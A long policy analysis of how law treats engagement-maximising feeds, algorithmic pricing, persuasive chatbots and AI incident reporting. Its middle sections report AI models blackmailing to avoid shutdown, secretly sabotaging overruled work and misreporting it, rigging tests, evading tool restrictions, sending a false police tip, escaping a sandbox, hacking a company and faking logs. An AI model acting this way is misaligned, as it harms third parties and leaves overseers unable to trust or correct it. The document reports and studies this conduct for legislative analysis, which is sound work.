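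The companies lost a similar argument in August, when a federal judge refused to block SB 976. He held that personalised feeds for minors were a "mirror" of users' own interests and not protected speech, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*. EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* dismisses the new suits as mostly repeats of old arguments, but EPIC filed a brief in the earlier case and is hardly neutral. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as expression, but declined to decide whether the same applies to feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour.

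Under that distinction, a feed's claim to be speech weakens the more purely it maximises engagement, because it contains less editorial judgment. A chatbot's developer would have a better argument, because the product generates language rather than ranking other people's videos. AB 1709 would not cover Juno anyway, because the bill defines an addictive feed as one that recommends media from other users.

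### The states' case against Meta

In 2023 a group of states sued Meta in federal court, and others sued in their own courts. They alleged that Meta had designed Instagram and Facebook to make children use them compulsively, had lied about the risks and had illegally collected data on children under 13. No law dealt specifically with engagement, so they relied largely on consumer protection statutes, as the states suing OpenAI do now.

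The federal trial began in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company had focused on how often and how long people used its products, even at the expense of their mental well-being. He explained that Meta earns nothing from people while they are away from its products, according to Ortutay and Chan's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended the company's record on child safety. Meta settled on 26 August, before Mark Zuckerberg had testified, and the judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

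The settlement changes how the apps work for users under 18. The Oregon Attorney General's *Attorney General Dan Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement* (2026) describes a combined limit of two hours a day across both apps, forced pauses after 15, 60 and 90 minutes, and a block on access from midnight to six in the morning. Only a parent can lift the daily limit or the night block, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta must also hide like counts, offer teenagers a feed that isn't personalised and accept an independent auditor, who can take concerns directly to the states.

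Sources disagree about how much Meta will pay. The Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026) reports at least $12.1 billion over ten years, plus another $5 billion if other large platforms adopt comparable protections. Oregon's attorney general describes the whole $17.1 billion as guaranteed. Meta's figure is $18 billion, which apparently includes a large award for Texas. At $17.1 billion, the average annual payment would be less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

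A company that makes its app less compulsive on its own may lose teenagers to a rival that doesn't, the kind of pressure El and Zou described. Under the settlement, the daily limit falls to one hour on each platform if Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accept similar limits. This condition gives Meta a reason to want rules for its competitors, and Meta has publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to follow.

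The settlement does not require Meta to stop optimising for engagement. A fourteen-year-old who keeps the personalised feed can still get one tuned to hold her attention, but for two hours a day instead of five. The settlement does almost nothing for adults. Because Meta settled, no court made a final ruling on whether designing an app for compulsive use is itself illegal. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue, so a court may still rule on this.

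### Pricing software as a comparison

Some software pursues profit directly, by setting prices. It can hurt customers without deceiving or pressuring anyone, and lawmakers have handled it differently.

Suppose two petrol stations on the same road both charge €2.00 a litre, though each could make a normal profit at €1.80. If one cuts its price to €1.90, it will win customers until the other notices. But if software checks the rival's price every few minutes and matches any cut immediately, the first station gains almost nothing by cutting. Both prices stay at €2.00, even if the owners have never spoken to each other.

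Learning software can find such a strategy by itself. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market, with no instruction to cooperate and no way to communicate. Profits typically rose 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to a monopolist's. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other responded with a cut, and both prices then gradually rose again. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found something similar at German petrol stations after pricing software became widespread in 2017. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software.

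American and European competition law is hard to apply here because its rules on price-fixing require some form of agreement or coordination between firms. Courts have long allowed a business to watch its rivals' prices and respond to them. If two programs independently learn that price cuts are unprofitable, no person has made an agreement. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software, because separate licences did not amount to an agreement restraining competition among the hotels.

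Antitrust law works better when competitors share data. RealPage sells software that recommends rents, trained partly on private data from competing landlords. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 and settled in November 2025. RealPage agreed to stop using rivals' private data when recommending a rent, and to train its models on private data only if it is at least a year old. It also agreed to remove or redesign features that held rents up and to accept a monitor, but it paid no fine. In October 2025, Greystar, the largest American landlord, and more than twenty other companies agreed to pay tenants over $141 million.

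New York and California then changed the law. New York prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents with software that gathers rent data from several landlords and recommends prices to them, so the state does not have to show a separate agreement among the landlords. RealPage sued to block that law on free speech grounds. California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers every industry. It prohibits businesses from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing anyone into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. It also helps plaintiffs get cases past the first stage.

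Neither state forbids software to maximise profit, and neither law clearly covers the petrol stations, whose programs share no data or supplier. Lawmakers made progress by forbidding something specific, mainly the pooling of competitors' data. They also had a benchmark, since economists can estimate what rents would be if landlords competed. Nobody has an equivalent estimate of how long a teenager would watch videos if the feed were not designed to keep her watching.

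### Who has to reveal the target

California's feature bans and Meta's settlement protect minors, and the DSA's risk duties protect users of the largest services in Europe. American adults can use general consumer laws, but neither American nor EU law appears to prohibit companies from maximising the time adults spend with their products.

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to name the criteria that matter most in their recommendations and explain their relative importance. A platform can probably comply by listing inputs, such as the videos a user has watched and the accounts they follow, without stating that the feed combines them to maximise watch time.

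Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document what a model "is designed to optimise for", although some open-source models are exempt. The same requirement will apply to high-risk systems from December 2027. But this documentation is for regulators, and the public has no right to see it. If Juno's company rents its model and tunes it only lightly, the company may not count as the model's developer, so nobody would have to document the target that affects Dana.

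Since November 2025, New York has required businesses to disclose, in a prescribed sentence next to the price, if an algorithm set that price using the customer's personal data. The customer learns that her data was used, but not whether the purpose was to give her a discount or to find the most she would pay.

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, go furthest. A provider must publish its algorithm's purpose, basic principles and main mechanisms, and may not use a model that leads users into addiction. Both requirements protect adults as well as children.

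Even a duty to publish a system's purpose could reveal very little. Juno's company might say it optimises for "meaningful connection" but measure connection by minutes of use. A regulator would learn more by asking which metric the company uses to decide whether to release a new version. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI gave more weight to trial results than to testers' doubts.

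## What do the laws say about models that deceive or act against instructions?

Someone chose the target behind the plea to Dana, much as OpenAI chose to train GPT-4o on users' ratings, even though nobody at Juno's company wrote the plea itself. Sometimes a model deceives someone, threatens someone or gets around a restriction while carrying out an ordinary task, without anyone having chosen such a target. A regulator then has no feature to ban and no target to change, but it can still make developers look for such behaviour and report it. The EU and three American states now have rules that do so.

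### Blackmail, sabotage and cheating in experiments

In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several developers in simulated companies. In one scenario, a model that handled a company's email found messages showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail or similar misconduct in as many as 96% of the tests, and that other companies' models behaved similarly. The models often did so despite explicit instructions.

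Anthropic then changed its safety training to teach the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour itself (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). According to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in that evaluation.

Models still behave badly in other scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed twelve newer models in a simulated AI lab whose managers had overruled the model's ethical objections to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run it replaced a data file with zeros, so the experiment had no effect, and then reported that everything had gone normally. It admitted the swap only when the project leader asked pointed questions. Ten of the other models never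 interfered secretly in a total of 200 runs, although most sometimes blocked or altered the work and told the team.

Companies increasingly run large teams of *agents*, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents in these teams read each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether cheating spreads in such teams, using about 20,000 agents in 17 experiments. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. It could submit correct code, report the fault, or violate its instructions by writing code that passed the faulty test.

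Among agents built on one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when they worked alone and 94% cheated when they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them (34%) cheated too. Models varied widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Agents could start cheating without any bad example. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents with no teammates' work to copy cheated. A manager could easily write that sentence in good faith, and her company may rent its model and have had no part in training it.

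The cheating did not always carry over to other work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming tasks, so it is uncertain how often cheating would start and spread this way in a real company.

### A false tip to the police

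On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four types of action. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. Anthropic described the real-world impact of these cases as minimal.

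Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 used a Philadelphia police form to submit a tip about an unsolved murder. The model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it reached a page about the case. It told the police that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had prohibited logins, purchases, destructive submissions and the entry of personal data, but it had not told the model to avoid sending forms altogether.

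The model broke no specific instruction, though it made a false statement that nobody wanted. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip marked as spam and that the website had never forwarded it to them. The police learned about the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, and called the delay unacceptable.

Most of the other actions did involve a restriction. Anthropic uses the term "persistence" for cases where Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around the obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic has changed its training in response. It has also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can show that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

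### What tests can show about ordinary use

Haiku 4.5, the model that sent the false tip, is also the first that heise online reports as getting a perfect score on the blackmail evaluation. A good result on one test may be a poor guide to how a model behaves elsewhere.

Experiments like Vaid's can show what makes misconduct more likely, because the groups differ in only one respect, but they can't show how often it happens in ordinary use. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and adjusted their scenarios to particular models, so they warn against ranking models by the results. Twenty runs can also miss a serious problem, since a model that sabotages one run in ten has a 12% chance (0.9^20) of sabotaging none of them.

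Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in 7% of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed to be a test. If that pattern is general, tests understate the danger. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of its 20 runs at the simulated lab, and it secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8. Twenty runs are too few to support a firm conclusion either way.

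The October incidents show that models also take unwanted actions outside simulations. But a list of incidents is not enough to calculate how often this happens unless the company also publishes how many tasks it checked and how much misconduct its checks would miss. Only the companies have the logs, which is a good reason for the law to make them report.

### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. Providers must assess and reduce the risks of these models and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must find another way to show that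 they comply with the act.

Signatories must always assess four risks. Two of them are help with weapons of mass destruction and help with cyberattacks. The others are closer to the subject here:

- *Harmful manipulation* means strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The methods include persuasion, deception and personalised targeting.
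- *Loss of control* means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code includes deception, resistance to changes in its goals and power-seeking among the possible sources.

For each risk, a signatory must decide in advance how much is acceptable, test the model (usually with help from outside evaluators), and send the AI Office a report by the time of release. Under the code, companies must also consider a model's tendencies, including a tendency to collude with other AI systems, and these are unusually close to what the experiments measured.

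The definition of manipulation depends on scale or the importance of the target, so it would include a model that could sway an election but not Juno's plea to Dana.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these duties, and Meta refused to sign. The underlying duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market before the duties began, providers have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

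### Three states, one template

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three as sharing a template, although their deadlines and checks differ:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
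|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue that triggers the full duties | Over $500 million a year | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
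| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

All three laws concern *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

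Blackmail is a form of extortion, and California's definition of theft includes theft by false pretences. The laws therefore cover coercion and deception by a model, but only when the risk is catastrophic. An agent that blackmails one executive does not meet that threshold under any of them unless its conduct indicates a risk of much greater harm.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident". According to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, the three laws define the term identically. It covers:

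1. unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or their theft or modification, if this results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury; and
4. a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring.

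The fourth type does not require an injury, but the deception must be aimed at the developer. A model that deceives a customer, a patient or a police force doesn't qualify. The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. California requires the framework to cover the risk that a model will circumvent oversight during internal use. Developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Each company writes its own framework and must then follow it by law.

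Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's audits should help with this. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that from 2028 an outside auditor with no financial interest in the developer must examine it every year. Law firms disagree about how much of the audit report the developer must disclose. Crowell says the developer must publish a high-level summary and give officials the report if they ask, while Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says it must publish a redacted copy and send the report to officials within 30 days.

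The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the fine probably deters less than the publicity.

### Was the false tip reportable?

Anthropic apparently had no legal duty to report the false police tip. Of the three laws, only California's was in force, and Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so it may not exceed the computing threshold. Even if it does, nobody died or was injured and no catastrophe occurred, which rules out three of the four types of incident. The fourth doesn't seem to apply either, because the model made its false statement to the police, not to Anthropic, and one invented tip is hardly evidence of greater catastrophic risk.

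The result would have been the same if the New York and Illinois laws had been in force. New York will also let members of the public report critical safety incidents, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, but an incident reported by a police force would still have to meet the same definition.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. It includes serious harm to a person's health or property and infringements of laws that protect fundamental rights. A tip that went into a spam folder does not qualify. If a European police force had believed the tip and detained an innocent man, however, that might well have been reportable to the AI Office, with a deadline of 15 days under the code. In California, it would probably not have been reportable unless the man was physically hurt.

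Pennsylvania makes it a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offence while knowing that one has none. This closely fits the tip, but the law requires a person who knew they had no information. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved, but did so voluntarily.

#### The harder case

The July attack on the AI company Hugging Face was much more serious, and it also went unreported under SB 53. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an isolated environment. Its agents used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test.

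Soon afterwards, Arnold and Llerena examined the deceptive-model definition and were unsure that the attack met any of its conditions. The agents might have deceived OpenAI, or they might simply have used every available means to solve the task. The evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, but not an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was catastrophic risk, because the attack caused limited financial damage and no injuries. Mission Local reports that on 10 August a state emergency official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

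Later evidence weakens that conclusion. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident and reported in late August that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks very much like using deceptive techniques to subvert monitoring. The state could still say that the attack did not materially increase catastrophic risk, but that is a prediction on which experts disagree, and the developer has to make it within 15 days.

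OpenAI may have had a clearer duty to report in Europe. The code it signed gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack. It is unclear how this rule applies to a test that partly used an unreleased model. The Commission also could not yet impose fines in July.

Voluntary disclosure has not reliably filled the gap. OpenAI let the outside investigators examine only 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May, and the investigators agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Reuters later linked the company to an earlier, undisclosed incident in which agents hijacked a German website.

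### Smaller harms, smaller developers and deployers

Most harm that deceptive agents could do is far below the catastrophic level. Lynch and colleagues describe a real example of coercion. An autonomous agent submitted code to matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The attack caused no physical injury and did not deceive the model's developer, so the three state laws would not require a report.

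The size thresholds leave out other cases. A company that trains a model with fewer than 10^26 operations has no duties under the state laws, however its model behaves. A developer above that threshold but with less than $500 million in revenue must publish basic information about its models and report critical incidents. But California's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident faces no fine under the act.

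The most important omission is probably the companies that use agents, since the state laws bind only the model's developer. Suppose an insurer rents a frontier model, has 200 agents process claims, and tells them that the system accepts any claim file with every box ticked. One agent ticks "medical records reviewed" without opening the records, the system accepts the file, and the other agents copy the first. Hundreds of people lose money because nobody has read their records. Vaid's results suggest that the insurer's sentence about acceptance could have started this, but the developer may never learn what happened.

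The claimants could still sue the insurer under ordinary contract or insurance law if they found out. From December 2027, deployers of high-risk systems in the EU will have to monitor them and report serious incidents, but the high-risk list does not clearly include software that settles insurance claims.

### The case for high thresholds

A low reporting threshold could overwhelm a small state office. A developer that runs a million agent tasks a day and finds some form of cheating in 1% of them would have to file 10,000 reports daily if every case counted. Most would involve something like an agent rigging a software test. California's emergency office told Mission Local that the state never meant SB 53 to cover every security problem at an AI company. Broad duties could also discourage careful testing, as Connecticut's chatbot law might.

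Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* adds that disclosure leaves room for experiment, and that rules should address demonstrated risks before hypothetical ones. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) is more balanced, warning that governments that act too early may entrench bad policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. It defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence first, but says California needs fuller information about serious incidents.

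These arguments are strongest for expensive duties such as annual audits, which could drive out small developers and do little for safety, and weaker for reporting. A report in New York must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena find it odd that such a light duty has such a high threshold. A law meant to gather evidence also works poorly if most reports follow deaths or billion-dollar losses, which would be public knowledge anyway.

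The summer's incidents have changed some minds. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company has now asked the state to strengthen SB 53. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revive parts of SB 1047.

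## Why are these harms harder to prove and to legislate against?

Even a stronger SB 53 would not help Dana, because an extra hour with Juno and a renewed subscription fall far short of a catastrophe. Suppose Juno's company has customers in Europe and New York, and someone tries to hold the company responsible for the plea under more ordinary laws. The table compares Dana's position with that of a fourteen-year-old who got the same reply.

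| Claim | What someone must show | Best evidence | Weak point for Dana | Weak point for the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful data use (GDPR) | The company used personal data without a lawful basis | Company records, consent forms | She may have consented | A parent may have consented |
| Disparate impact | A practice disadvantages a protected group | Results for each group | No group did worse | Same |
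| EU manipulation ban | A banned practice that distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm | Training targets, product trials, user data | Harm and its cause | Same, though the authority has less to prove |
| New York's chatbot law | The company offered a forbidden feature | The conversation itself | The law allows the plea once she proves her age | She may have fooled the age check |

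### Four claims over one reply

The data claim is the easiest to prove, because the GDPR requires the company to be able to show that it complied. Dana can ask for her file, and a regulator can ask what lawful basis the company had for working out which replies keep divorced people talking. If she clearly consented to that, the claim will probably fail. The child's own consent would not be valid in Germany, where a parent must agree for anyone under 16. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that people can claim compensation under the GDPR for distress they prove they suffered, even if it was not serious.

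But winning this claim would only change what the company does with data. Juno could make the same plea using only Dana's message that she was about to delete the app. The equivalent American suits, which accuse companies of wiretapping through chatbots, have the same limit because they concern what chatbots collect, not how they influence people. These suits rose from 2 in 2021 to 30 in 2025, according to Baker Botts' *AI chatbot regulation 78 state bills 58 lawsuits* (2026).

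The discrimination claim would fail almost immediately, because Juno did not refuse anyone a job, a loan or a flat. Even if the law covered companion apps, a claim would require a difference between groups. If 60 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men stay after the plea, the ratio of the two rates is 1, so the company passes even though 120 people stayed after saying they were leaving.

The EU's manipulation ban fits the facts best but requires the most proof. If the company tested two farewells and kept the one that held users longer, that trial would be excellent evidence of both the technique and its effect. An authority can demand those records, but Dana can't see them before she complains. Her case would probably fail because the ban requires significant harm. In the child's case, the authority doesn't have to prove a manipulative technique or an impaired decision, but it must still link a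 harm, such as her lost sleep, to Juno. The ban entitles neither of them to compensation. This supports the argument in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (Mei and Sag, 2025) that EU rules on AI mainly manage risk, despite their language of rights.

New York's law makes the child's case simple because a screenshot of the plea is nearly all the evidence the attorney general needs. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) requires the attorney general to run a website for complaints and lets him or her sue a company that is only "about to" break the law. Contract terms can't waive the company's liability.

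Once Dana proves that she is an adult, none of this protects her. New York's 2025 companion law still applies, but the plea doesn't break it. The law requires a suicide protocol and, under the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), a notice at the start and at least every three hours that she is not communicating with a human. Violations can cost a company up to $15,000 a day, according to Carpenter Wellington's *New State AI Companion Chatbot Laws Impose Safety Standards*.

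### Where persuasion ends

A ban on manipulation has to allow ordinary persuasion, and recent experiments show how hard it is to distinguish the two. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to text chats in which either an AI system or a human tried to change their mind about a British policy question. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research. The AI systems still moved people 4.6 percentage points further.

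The researchers then tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 against professional fundraisers. After the chat, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a fundraiser gave about 7p more and those who talked to Claude gave about 21p more.

It is hard to say that Claude manipulated anyone, because the researchers had told it to share concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Most people would call that honest persuasion, at least if the facts were true.

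In the policy debates, the AI systems' advantage seems to have come from the number of claims they made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human length and speed, they made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted how far people's views moved better than the number of accurate claims did. How strongly people suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

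This is hard to legislate against because giving someone information is the standard example of respecting their judgment, yet nobody can check 37 claims in 15 minutes. A rule against false statements might cover the inaccurate claims, but to enforce a rule against bypassing people's reasoning, a court would have to decide how many true statements are too many.

The AI systems' effect on people's attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. An authority looking for lasting change would find little, even if the change had lasted long enough to affect a vote or a purchase.

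### How much influence is too much?

Influence has no accepted threshold like the four-fifths rule in hiring, although researchers can measure it.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and studied 3,160 people who used it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else used a normal chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

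The open conversation moved support for the policy by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on that measure may be zero. However, a more sensitive scale that combined three questions detected a very small effect. The covert effect was small partly because the chatbot raised the policy in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. The covert arguments also did little to persuade the people who received them. Adjusting for exposure doubled the estimated effect on the combined scale, but only to about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A brief remark in a chat about something else may be much less persuasive than a whole conversation on the subject.

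These results make it hard for lawmakers to decide what to target. A law against hidden techniques would cover the covert chatbot, which barely changed anyone's mind, while a law based on effects would be more likely to cover the open conversation, in which people could easily tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

The results are reassuring about a single covert instruction on one political topic, basic income, but much less so about companion apps. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of the participants, the chatbot had secret instructions to favour social media. This hidden slant had about five times the effect of the eight weeks of covert persuasion, and around 60% of its effect remained three weeks later. Covert influence can therefore work when the conversation is already about the subject it targets.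 Basic income seldom comes up unprompted, but people often talk to a companion app about their feelings and their relationship with it.

Even small effects can matter, since a chatbot that changed the votes of 1% of its ten million users would change 100,000 votes. The trial, with 2,566 respondents, could not distinguish a shift of that size from zero. An authority with a bigger trial would still have to decide whether 1 point was too much. Equal pass rates are an obvious baseline in hiring, but zero influence is not a realistic baseline for a chatbot, because even a fair answer about basic income will change some people's minds.

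### What would she have done otherwise?

Causation is a further obstacle, and some simple arithmetic shows why it is worse for individuals than for regulators. Suppose that 10 of every 100 users stay for another hour after a neutral farewell and 20 of every 100 stay after a plea. If the plea drove nobody away:

- Users who stayed after the plea: 20
- Users who would have stayed anyway: 10
- Chance that the plea kept any one of the 20: 10 / 20 = 50%

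American civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%. The plea kept ten of the 20, but if no one can tell which ten, each has only a 50% chance of being one of them and could lose her case. Courts have faced the same problem with toxic chemicals, where a substance can double the rate of a disease without anyone knowing which patients it made ill. A regulator that sues over the whole practice doesn't have to identify the ten.

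But it would need the figures, and only the company has everyone's conversations. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's replies, so independent auditors could detect it by sending the same prompts repeatedly and looking for changes. That should work for political slant. People noticed in May 2025 when xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into chats about baseball.

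It works less well for Juno. An auditor's new account doesn't have a divorce or six months of history, so it may never get the reply that Dana got. Auditors could read real users' conversations instead, but these contain the health data and confidences that privacy law protects.

### Could a benchmark serve as a legal test?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a method of scoring the replies, so it could give regulators a numerical score. The best-known benchmark for manipulative chatbots is DarkBench, which Esben Kran and colleagues published in 2025. It uses 660 prompts designed to elicit six kinds of dark pattern, including sycophancy, claims to be humanlike and attempts to make users feel attached. Other language models judge the replies. Across 14 models, an average of 48% of replies showed the pattern being tested, and the rates for individual models ranged from 30% to 61%.

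Later benchmarks test situations closer to Dana's. INTIMA, from the AI company Hugging Face, uses 368 prompts about companionship to check whether a model encourages attachment or maintains boundaries. HumaneBench tests how models treat users' wellbeing under different instructions. About two thirds of the models it tested became actively harmful when told to disregard wellbeing, so a model's good score is weak evidence of how an app will behave if its owner has instructed or tuned the model differently.

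Such a score is more useful under some laws than others. In New York, a single forbidden reply to a child can be a violation, so a test that produces one is direct evidence. Under the EU's ban, a score could help show that a system used a given technique, but not that the technique affected anyone or caused harm. Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed. Developers can also train their models on published prompts, so a regulator would have to keep some prompts secret.

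The farewell study by De Freitas and colleagues may be a better model for a legal test, because it examined finished apps in one specific situation. Suppose a law allowed manipulative replies to at most 10% of goodbyes. Chai's rate was 13.5% in 200 conversations. The standard error is √(0.135 × 0.865 / 200), or 2.4 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 18%, and the regulator could not be confident that Chai had broken the law. With 2,000 conversations at the same rate, the range would shrink to about 12% to 15%, which is entirely above the limit.

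The 10% limit in this example is arbitrary, but so was the four-fifths threshold, which courts have worked with for decades. So an accepted threshold is lacking partly because nobody has chosen one.

### Speech or product design?

Any rule that American legislators choose must comply with the First Amendment. FIRE, a free-speech group, argues that chatbot output is protected speech because of the rights of the developer who created the chatbot and the users who prompt it, not any rights of the machine. If a court decides that a law restricts speech because of its content, it usually applies *strict scrutiny*. The state must then show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and few laws pass.

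*Chiles v. Salazar*, which the Supreme Court decided on 31 March 2026, may help chatbot companies. The court held that Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors must face strict scrutiny as applied to a counsellor who only talks with her clients. *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope* (Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin, 2026) reports that lawyers are already using the decision in other disputes, although the majority described it as narrow. A company could argue that if a state needs a compelling reason to restrict what a licensed counsellor tells a child, it also needs one to restrict what a chatbot tells one. New York could answer that Colorado had taken sides in a debate, whereas a rule against chatbots that pretend to be lonely doesn't favour any opinion.

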